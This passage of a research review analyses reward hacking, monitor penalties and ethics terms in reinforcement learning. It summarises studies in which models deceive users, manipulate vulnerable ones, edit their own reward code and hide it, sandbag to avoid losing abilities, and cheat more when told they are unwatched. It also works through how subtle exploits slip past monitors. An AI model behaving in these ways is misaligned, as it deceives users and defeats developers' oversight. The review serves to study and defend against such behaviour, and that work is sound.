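| Reward shaping, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text says 64% at one point, but its tables give 39%.)

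The random agent's results suggest why reducing harm lowered task performance so little. The random agent did nearly as much harm as CALM while making far less progress, so most of CALM's harm probably didn't help it progress, and preventing that harm wouldn't hold it back. CALM also got through less than 4% of each game on average. Human experts, who finished the games and took few unnecessary immoral actions, had an immorality score of 14.12. The difficult choices between progress and morality may therefore come in parts of the games that the agents never reached.

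Even with the true labels, agents did much more harm under reward shaping than under policy shaping. A deduction of 0.5 deters an action only if the agent expects to gain less than 0.5 from it, as the break-even rule implies for a perfect monitor. The agent also has to do the harm before it can learn from the deduction.

### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, puts more weight on social decisions. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with over half a million scenes. Language models labelled the scenes for harm to other characters' well-being, attempts to gain power, and violations such as deception and killing. The researchers found that the models labelled better than human annotators.

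Pan and colleagues found some tension between reward and ethical behaviour, but reported that their steering methods could improve both. According to the summary of their results in *AI Deception* (2023), reinforcement-learning agents without an ethics term achieved the most and behaved the worst. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports that adding an artificial conscience improved behaviour in ten categories of harm but made deception, betrayal and trespassing worse.

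Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, reran the main agents on ten of the games. They compared the conscience, which penalises harmful actions during training, with a method that steers a finished agent. For each type of harm, they trained a classifier to predict whether an action involves it. At test time, the steered agent chooses action a with probability

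π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_ethics(a)

P_RL comes from the agent's Q-values, and P_ethics comes from the classifier, which gives more probability to actions that look harmless. The agent chooses actions using P_RL alone at α = 0 and P_ethics alone at α = 1.

The scores below come from this rerun, not the original MACHIAVELLI experiments. Random play scores 100 on violations and power-seeking by definition. The row for α = 0.2 comes from the paper's extended version, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

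| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering gives better alignment than training with a conscience. On total violations, though, the conscience seems to offer the better trade-off. It kept 93% of the points, while steering with α = 0.2 reached the same violation score but kept only 65%. Compared with the conscience, steering with α = 0.5 removes about six more units of violations but earns twelve fewer points. At α = 1, the agent earns no more than random play.

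Steering works better against one chosen type of harm. At α = 1, an agent steered only against killing scored 50 on killing, compared with 102 for the agent trained with a conscience. A different agent, steered only against deception, scored 65 on deception, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a conscience.

Much of the drop in total violations may have little to do with ethics. When the researchers reversed the classifiers to push the points-only agent towards harm, total violations were still only 108 at α = 0.2 and 110 at α = 0.8, far below the unsteered agent's 162. At α = 0.2, an agent steered *towards* killing scored 117 on killing, compared with 162 for the unsteered agent.

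A likely explanation is that steering in either direction makes the agent play more randomly. If no available action involves killing, the classifier scores them all about equally, so mixing in its choices resembles mixing in random ones. Comparing the two directions is therefore more informative than comparing either with the unsteered agent. At α = 0.8, killing scored 74 when the classifier discouraged it and 144 when it encouraged it, and deception scored 71 and 159, respectively. The classifiers clearly affect the harm they target. To measure how much they contribute to the lower total, researchers would need to mix the same agent's choices with purely random ones.

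The classifiers also raise many false alarms. On average they catch about 90% of harmful actions, but their F1 score, which combines the share of harms caught with the share of flags that are correct, is only 24%. The figures for killing imply that about one flag in nine is correct. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this acceptable because false alarms make the agent more cautious, but the false alarms probably also lower its game score.

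### Why steering leaves the preference in place

Suppose an agent has learned that killing a guard earns points, and chooses to kill with probability 0.9. A perfect classifier gives killing a probability of zero. With α = 0.5, the agent still kills with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Setting α to zero restores the original 0.9, because steering never updates the Q-values. A developer can therefore adjust the agent without retraining it, but anyone who can remove the classifier can restore the agent's original behavior.

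The unchanged Q-values also affect what the agent does before it meets the guard, because Q-learning passes expected rewards back to earlier choices. The corridor that leads to the guard keeps the high value it got from the killing, so the steered agent still tends to walk down it. The classifier discourages the killing only after that. A penalty in the training reward would lower the value of both the killing and the corridor. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* notes that in some scenes the agent can't make progress without a violation. An agent that keeps heading for them will either commit the violation or get stuck.

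The agent trained with a conscience may have kept so many points because it could look for other ways to score during training. The steered agent had learned how to score when nothing was forbidden.

Policy shaping during training, as in Jiminy Cricket, falls between the two. The agent rarely tries a banned action, so it may never learn that the action earns reward. But if it has already learned this, the ban gives it no new evidence, so the action's high Q-value can remain.

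### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 points and the other player earns none. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player 1 more point in that round, but cooperating adds 2 points to the players' combined total.

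Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used this game to train Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with rewards based on two moral theories. Their deontological reward penalizes the model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated. The penalty depends only on recorded moves, so it applies to every such defection and nothing else. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.

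With the payoffs above, adding a fine of more than 1 to the selfish payoff makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, at least within a single round. No fine applies after the other player defects, so defecting still earns the higher reward in that case. The combined reward therefore favours a model that copies the other player's move.

The utilitarian reward favours cooperation even with a player who always defects, because the players' combined payoff is then 4, compared with 2 if both defect. The model would earn 0 in every round while the other player earns 4. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for selfish players to exploit.

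Tennant and colleagues also trained the model first on the selfish payoff and then on a moral reward. The moral reward made it unlearn the selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games. The transfer was limited when the researchers swapped the tokens for the two actions, which suggests that the model had partly learned to prefer a particular token.

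Later work has moved away from adding a moral reward to a selfish one. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o on choices calculated from either a selfish or a moral utility function. The moral function comes from an economic theory in which an agent puts some weight, κ, on what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. In a single round with the payoffs above, the advantage of cooperating is

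2κ − (1 − κ) = 3κ − 1

so the agent should cooperate whenever κ is above one third. This approach settles the conflict before training starts, because the model only copies the resulting choices and never receives a payoff for defecting.

An and Du, in *MoralReason*, use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason within a chosen moral framework, with data based on 680 ambiguous scenarios. Rewarding the reasoning creates a new loophole, since a reward from a judge model can pay for moral language without changing what the model does, as Singh (2026) argues in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*

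### Better on average, or only in the worst cases?

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) provides the most careful comparison of ethics terms. It uses Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters, and sets up situations where the unethical action usually earns more reward. In one, the agent must not kill harmless animals, even though killing them is an easier way to get food than growing plants. In another, it must not cut more than eight units of wood per episode.

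They compared four ways of using the same ethics signal:

- a fixed penalty, which in some versions also ends the episode
- a weighted sum, with ethics weights from 0.1 to 10
- an adjustable multiplier that limits the average number of violations
- a utility that scores each episode separately

The agent trained on game reward alone earned 37.1 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of episodes. All four methods could bring killings close to zero, but the reward then fell to about 31 or 32, a loss of roughly 16%. Between these extremes, no method earned clearly more reward than the others at a given average rate of violations.

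The methods did differ in their worst episodes. The fourth method multiplies the episode's game reward by a factor that stays close to 1 up to a chosen number of violations and drops close to 0 beyond it, then subtracts a small penalty for each violation. Good behaviour in other episodes can't make up for a bad one, because the agent gets almost no credit for any episode that breaks the limit. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in this utility, and these changes add up to the episode's final utility. Potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged through the same cancellation, but they are added to the game reward. Here the changes in utility replace the game reward, so they do affect which policy is best.

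The table compares agents with similar rewards in the animal task. The utility allowed one killing per episode.

| Method | Game reward | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted sum also earned slightly more reward, so part of its longer tail may reflect a different trade-off between reward and violations. The per-episode utility's advantage over the limit on the average is small here but much larger in the wood task, where 10% of its episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% under the limit on the average, at about the same reward. Singh and colleagues used only three seeds, one of which collapsed in the wood task. Still, this is good evidence that an ethics term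 can prevent the worst episodes without reducing average reward any further.

### Whether an agent could game the ethics labels

Jiminy Cricket's immorality score is largely independent of the training signal, because the conscience was trained on separate data and the researchers used the game labels only for evaluation, except in the runs with true labels. The gap between 1.90 with the conscience and 0.13 with the true labels therefore measures how much harm the conscience missed. The conscience was correct only 63.4% of the time on a difficult test of moral judgement, and it scores each action without information about its consequences. Since CALM generates the wording of its own actions, training could in principle favour harmful actions that sound innocent.

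The labels are open to dispute. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) describes a check in which crowd workers saw 210 of the labelled situations in context and considered 81% of them morally significant.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on MACHIAVELLI's labels and evaluated the agents with the same kind of labels, so any harm the labels don't cover would be missing from both training and evaluation. The total number of violations can also stay the same when an agent replaces one kind of violation with another. Killing was negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because lying is often the milder option in the games. Most people would prefer a lie to a killing, but each adds one violation to the total.

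In Craftax, the same detector both penalises the agent and evaluates it, so an agent that learned to exploit gaps in the detector would still pass its evaluation. Singh and colleagues rejected the game's own achievement flags, which record only the first killing of each type of creature and would have made unsafe agents look better. Their replacement still misses a killing if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory within the same step. In a third task, about proportional force, the detector uses only distance, so it counts killing a faraway archer as unprovoked even if the archer is attacking.

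## When does alignment training leave the exploit in place but out of sight?

A penalty lowers the reward only for exploits that the monitor flags, and alignment data directly changes behaviour only on prompts like those it contains. The policy that scores best on both signals may therefore use an exploit that the monitor misses, or behave well on prompts like those in the alignment data and exploit the task reward everywhere else. Either can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

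### Exploits that the monitor misses

The break-even rule treats an exploit as one behaviour with one detection rate, but most exploits come in several forms. Suppose a monitor catches an obvious form 90% of the time and a subtle form 20% of the time, and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. Both forms always earn the task reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The average rewards are then:

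| Penalty per flag | Obvious exploit | Subtle exploit | Honest attempt | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | −4.4 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0 |

The subtle exploit is the best option at any penalty between 0 and 5, and the blank answer is best above 5. No penalty makes honest work the best choice. With this monitor, a penalty can do that only on problems the policy solves more than half the time.

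A penalty of 1 could still appear to work. If the policy switches entirely from the obvious exploit to the subtle one, the share of flagged responses falls from 90% to 20%, even though every response is still an exploit.

Training can shift the policy toward the subtle form of the exploit only if the policy sometimes produces that form. With a penalty of 1 and a KL strength b of 0.05, a subtle exploit that starts as one response in 100,000 would make up about 37% of responses at the optimum. But a run that samples only a few thousand responses would probably never produce it.

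*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a substitution of this kind. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to win positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. When trained on feedback alone, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lies stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less able to recognise as harmful. The falling monitor accuracy that Wong and colleagues saw in some penalised coding runs may have a similar cause.

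### Good behaviour on some prompts, exploits on others

Now suppose that half the training prompts are coding problems, which only the tests score, and half are chat questions, which only an honesty judge scores. With a weight w on honesty, the policy's combined score is

½ × (task reward on coding problems) + ½w × (honesty in chat)

No prompt contributes to both terms, so a policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can maximise each term separately, by exploiting every coding problem where that increases the reward and being perfectly honest in chat. Raising w from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change this behaviour, because the policy already gets the highest possible score on both objectives. A developer would see both scores rise and would get little warning from measuring gradient conflict, since the gradients of objectives on such different prompts can be nearly orthogonal.

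Only generalisation from chat to code could prevent this split. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests for this generalisation fairly directly.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, to follow a short constitution. One of its rules forbids gaming an evaluation. They used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge model scored how well each answer followed the constitution. They then trained the resulting models and the original model on coding environments that all contained exploits.

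The problems used to measure hacking had tests that contradicted the task, so a model could pass only by cheating. On short coding problems of this kind, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to hack.

In some runs, the researchers kept rewarding models for following the constitution during the coding training. About a quarter of the text in each step came from chat questions, including some about not gaming a metric, with answers scored by the constitution judge. These models hacked no less on the coding problems than models trained without the chat questions.

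The constitution did reduce hacking elsewhere. After the same coding training, the constitution-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model on a set of mostly non-coding tasks that state a gameable grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". The good behaviour therefore lasted best on tasks unlike those where training rewarded hacking, roughly as the two-prompt argument predicts.

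This is the closest available test of the argument, but it used one small model and one round of constitution training for each version of the rules. Every coding environment was hackable, which is unrealistic. The constitution questions were single-turn, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that multi-turn agentic tasks, or more of this training, might work better.

The hacks were also harder to catch on larger software tasks, where three monitor models flagged fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues think this is because the constitution-trained models hacked on different tasks, where cheating is harder to recognise. Earlier work that they cite found that penalising a model for what a monitor sees in its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. Such a penalty can't have caused the difference here, because the coding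 training didn't use a monitor.

### How sharply behaviour can depend on the prompt

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and for refusing the same requests in plain language. Within 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82%, while its rate for plain requests barely changed.

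Constitution training delayed the exploit. At 60 steps the exploit rate was about 60%, but by 120 steps it was 85–91%, compared with 92% for the original model. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Removing the rule against harm from the constitution made little difference to the delay, so that rule probably didn't cause it.

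A further run used an arbitrary cue, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it. Midway through training, though, it had also given harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the paragraph. The harmful behaviour first spread and then narrowed to the prompts where it was rewarded. A developer who tested only at the end of training, using only requests without the paragraph, would have missed it.

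The researchers designed that reward to produce a split. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the split arose from differences between users. In one task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit or temptation, and only 2% of them gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged it. The model learned to identify these users from background information and encourage them to give in, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

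Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety data into the training, in a version of the task where every user rewarded encouragement. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested for a more serious exploit, in which a model edits its own reward code. The researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from political flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of its reward code, which it had never seen in training. The model edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and covered its tracks in seven of those. A model without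 this training made no attempts in 100,000 trials.

The researchers also added training against a preference model, which gives higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not significantly change the rate of reward tampering, but tampering was so rare that a moderate effect would be hard to detect. For example, if two versions of a model tampered 45 and 30 times in the same number of trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

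Training the model specifically not to flatter users worked better than general harmlessness training. It substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. The setting was very artificial, since Anthropic told the model it was in training and gave it a private space for planning. The study is still a useful early example of general harmlessness training failing to remove an exploit that training against a related behaviour partly removed.

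### Harmful data mixed with good data

Conditional misalignment can also arise without any reward, as in the insecure-code experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. A model trained on insecure code can become broadly misaligned and, for example, praise dictators or recommend dangerous treatments. The researchers tested whether mixing harmless chat data in with the code, or training on it afterwards, prevents this.

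They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without the Python-template cue, and sampled 100 answers to each. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
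| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

For GPT-4o, diluting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly reduced the rate of misalignment when the cue was present. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture.

The cue can also be a topic rather than formatting. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked about making money quickly in the maritime industry.

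Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit the harmful examples by changing its behaviour either everywhere or only in contexts like those of the examples. Training on ordinary chat data counteracts the general change, but it does little to counteract the context-specific one because the data contains no insecure code or fish recipes. This is the same distinction as in the two-prompt argument, with examples in place of rewards.

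The results for later training are much less worrying than those for mixing. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% of the 2,400 answers is roughly ten misaligned answers, compared with about one under ordinary prompts. In earlier work the researchers cite, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. The 10,000 chat examples therefore seem to have removed nearly all of the cued misalignment as well. A small amount also remained in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers trained on as many as 43,000 chat examples.

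These models were trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so no task reward kept reinforcing the harmful behaviour while training on chat data worked against it. A persistent reward could make such behaviour harder to remove, but reinforcement learning might also make it less conditional, because the model learns from its own responses.

In one experiment that addresses the second possibility, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for this and for truthful answers to everything else. They then asked the trained models the eight open-ended questions with the same system prompt. A model trained on its own wrong answers was misaligned in 11.6% of cases, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's wrong answers.

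Dubiński and colleagues also describe a result from Anthropic's reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks. After a model had learned to hack rewards, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. This is stronger evidence for concealment in practice than the fine-tuning results, although the safety training came after the reward hacking, so the two did not compete during training.

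### When honest behaviour is the easier solution

Alignment training can lead to honest behaviour instead of a hidden exploit if honest behaviour earns nearly as much reward as the exploit and the policy rarely produces the exploit to begin with.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, examined when alignment training hides an exploit without removing it. They trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks adapted from Williams and colleagues. Half of the simulated users gave better feedback for harmful validation. But the reward was a prediction of the user's overall satisfaction, so a safe answer could also score well by being warm or personal.

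In the therapy task, larger models learned to exploit vulnerable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and its worst exploitation during training. The larger models' highest-scoring answers to these users tended to be less harmful, so they had found a safer way to earn the reward.

The relationship reversed in the other two tasks, with correlations of +0.81 when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful and +0.72 when they asked political questions. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features of the tasks, such as whether the prompt casts the model as a therapist and whether the model must infer from a user's writing style what kind of answer will please them. A more capable model is plausibly better both at writing safe answers that people like and at recognising the people it can exploit.

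Each run by Eshuijs and colleagues sampled only 3,000 responses, so an exploit that started in 0.1% of responses would appear only about three times unless training made it more common. A model that rarely produces exploits at the start therefore has some protection against learning them, at least in short runs. Training on another model's answers removes that protection, because it can introduce exploits that the model would never have produced itself.

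Training is most likely to produce an exploit that the monitor misses when honest attempts often fail and the exploit has many variants. The model is most likely to use the exploit on task prompts but not on alignment prompts when the alignment data looks very different from the task data and the task reward keeps reinforcing the exploit. This split offers no advantage if the alignment objective also scores the task responses and its monitor detects the exploit.

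### Measuring the true reward separately

The most direct way to tell a hidden exploit from a suppressed one is to rescore the responses with a measure that training did not use.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures the gap between the rewards from an insecure verifier and a secure one. For coding, the secure verifier can be a second set of tests that the program can't alter. If 80% of programs pass the insecure tests, 50% pass the secure ones, and a monitor flags 2% as exploits, then at least 28% pass the insecure tests, fail the secure ones, and go unflagged.

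Some of these may not be exploits. EleutherAI found that many of its apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the insecure tests were too limited to catch. Comparing the gap with that of a model trained without the loophole would help separate the two, because ordinary bugs should appear in both models. Problems that can only be passed by cheating, like those Khursheed and colleagues used, avoid the ambiguity.

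### Testing prompts that resemble training

A separate measure of the true reward is of little use if the test prompts never trigger the exploit. Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity. They recommend examining the model's responses to its training prompts, which usually only the developer can do.

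The comparison should cover both ordinary prompts and prompts that share features with the training data, such as its topic, format or tools. It should also include the model from before training, since the cue alone might cause bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o with the coding cue and found no misaligned answers.

Detecting rare behaviour requires large samples. If a model gives no bad answers in 800 attempts, its true rate of bad answers could still be almost 0.4% (the 95% upper limit). The 0.41% rate that remained after the 10,000 chat examples would produce only about three bad answers in a test of that size. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were harmful may also never think to ask the model about fishing trips.

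### Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour

Some models may behave well because they infer that someone is checking. A developer can test for this by telling the model that nobody is watching and seeing whether its behaviour changes. But the model may infer that the message is part of the test.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) try to make the message more believable by fine-tuning the model on about two million tokens of invented documents that present the message as reliable. In one test, the model sells fitness subscriptions for a company that sends its renewal notice only after the cancellation deadline, and a customer asks whether there is anything to know before paying. The message in this test is an IT notice in the prompt saying that conversations are not being saved, and the invented documents explain why such notices are always accurate.

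The researchers first looked for models that already behaved this way, but none of the 13 open models they tried did so reliably. They therefore instructed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 to pursue a hidden goal only when unwatched. They also used a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to seek reward. Its prompt described how the oversight worked but included no instruction to pursue a goal. The table shows how often each model misbehaved before and after fine-tuning on the documents.

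| Test and model | Watched, before | Watched, after | Unwatched, before | Unwatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the renewal terms, Kimi | 3% | 14% | 11% | 90% |
| Falsifying results, Kimi, first message | 1% | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Falsifying results, Kimi, second message | 1% | 1% | 15% | 59% |
| Cheating on an incorrect test, DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 16% | 58% |
| Cheating on tests that reject valid answers, Kimi | 3% | 32% | 39% | 100% |
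| Hiding the renewal terms, reward-seeking GPT OSS | under 1% | under 1% | 9% | 33% |

In a reversed version of the test, the message said that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities. Kimi deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards. It never did so without the message.

The method did not always work. Putting the message in a code comment hardly changed the rate of falsified results. The researchers also excluded one coding task after seeing its results, because cheating there had increased under observation and the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour had shrunk.

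A large increase in unwatched misbehaviour could mean that fine-tuning revealed an existing tendency or created a new one. The prompt supplied the tendency for Kimi and DeepSeek, so those results mainly show that the documents made the message more believable. The reward-seeking GPT OSS is a better test, and Haroen and colleagues ran four checks on it.

The original GPT OSS, which had no reward-seeking training, was given the same documents, and its misbehavior rate stayed well under 1%. This is the best evidence that the documents don't create the tendency by themselves. Documents on an unrelated subject raised the reward-seeking model's rate of misbehavior when unwatched only from 9% to 16%, an increase that could be due to chance.

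The other two checks are less conclusive. Misbehaviour on unrelated tests fell after fine-tuning, in one case from 36% to zero, but the researchers think fine-tuning had probably damaged the model. The rate at which the model believed the message and behaved honestly anyway fell from 39% to 34%, which was not a significant change.

The fine-tuning probably revealed existing tendencies more than it created new ones, at least in the reward-seeking model. Haroen and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning could have taught a tendency that appears only alongside the message. Kimi's results are also a reason for caution, since its cheating on one set of coding tests rose from 3% to 32% even when it was told that a monitor was active.

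A negative result would prove little, because the model may not have believed the documents or may have had too little to gain from misbehaving. The test also detects only behaviour that depends on being watched, so a model that cheats whenever a prompt looks like a coding task, whether or not it is being watched, could easily pass.

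## Is it better to remove the conflict than to balance it?

If a coding environment stops rewarding overwritten tests, there is no conflict left to balance. The exploit gets no reward, while an honest attempt gets s on average, so honest work has the higher expected reward on every problem the policy solves at least some of the time. A penalty has the same effect only if it exceeds the break-even level, and it requires a monitor throughout training.

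Repairing the reward often takes little work as well. For instance, the developer can run the tests in a separate process that the submitted program can't alter. On problems the policy never solves, a blocked exploit and an honest failure both earn zero, so training at least doesn't favour the exploit. One objection is that developers can block only the loopholes they know about, and no evaluation checks everything that matters.

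### What an evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize this reply as a theorem. They adapt a model from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks their employer finds hard to measure.

In Wang and Huang's version, the quality of a response has N dimensions, such as passing the tests, security and readability, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. Dimension i is worth w_i to the developer, and the reward pays r_i for it if the evaluation covers it. The agent then behaves as if the dimension had the weight

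λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)w_i if it does not

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Uncovered dimensions always get the lowest weight relative to their true worth. Since the budget is fixed, the agent puts less effort into them than the developer would want, and total quality falls short of the best achievable. The proof holds for any training method, as long as λ is above zero and K is below N.

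A small example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation covers one of them with r = w = 1, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. The agent's best effort on a dimension is then proportional to the square of its weight.

| λ | Agent's weights (covered, uncovered) | Share of effort | True quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 0.9 | 55% and 45% | 0.1% |
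| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 80% and 20% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0.1 | 99% and 1% | 22.6% |

Some loss is inevitable in this model, but it can be trivial. The theorem applies equally to a program with slightly too few comments and to one that overwrites its tests.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds another dimension on which the work can go wrong. They assume that T tools create at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If α is 0.2, ten tools create at least 19 dimensions, and one check per tool would cover at most 53% of them. With a hundred tools, there are at least 1,090 dimensions, and the same approach would cover at most 9%. This is a good reason to expect gaps in the evaluation of agents.

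They then conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but that doesn't follow. If the example above had 100 equally valuable dimensions and the evaluation covered only one, the loss at λ = 0.5 would drop from 5.1% to 0.5%. At λ = 0.9 it would stay at about 23%. A single over-rewarded dimension draws a limited amount of effort, and the agent still divides the rest correctly among the other dimensions.

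Their proposed method for predicting hacking before deployment has a similar flaw. It predicts that an agent will neglect a covered dimension if the reward for it is less than the dimension is worth, but the agent's effort depends on how the dimension's weight compares with the others. If r is 0.9 in the two-dimension example with λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.95 and 0.5, and the covered dimension gets 78% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%.

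The paper contains no experiments. Wang and Huang conjecture, but say they have not proved, that a sufficiently capable agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better.

The model still shows that a developer can reduce the loss by covering more of what matters or by lowering λ. Incomplete coverage means that closing one loophole won't be enough, but it isn't a reason to leave a known loophole open, especially one like the replaced test function, which gives the full reward for almost no effort.

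### Searching for loopholes before training

Developers can also look for loopholes they don't yet know about. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate this search when the reward comes from a learned reward model.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while a small classifier called the Auditor learns to catch it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs A, its estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximises

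R + c log A

minus a KL penalty, where R is the reward model's score and c is a fixed weight. The second term is near zero when the Auditor trusts the response and strongly negative when it doesn't, so the Hacker has to keep finding exploits that the Auditor misses.

The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that passed a check against the true task measure. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers favour those that score higher than the preferred answer and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

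In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R × A^γ. With γ = 3, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward, and one rated at 0.2 keeps less than 1%. This is a graded version of giving the task reward only when a monitor approves. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained" column shows results after the researchers used the Hacker's outputs to repair the reward model.

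| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with retrained reward model | RL with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

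The Auditor reduced every exploit with little or no loss of ability, and the pattern was the same on two other models. GPT-4, not the Auditor, judged which programs gamed the tests, so the improvement isn't just the policy learning to satisfy the Auditor.

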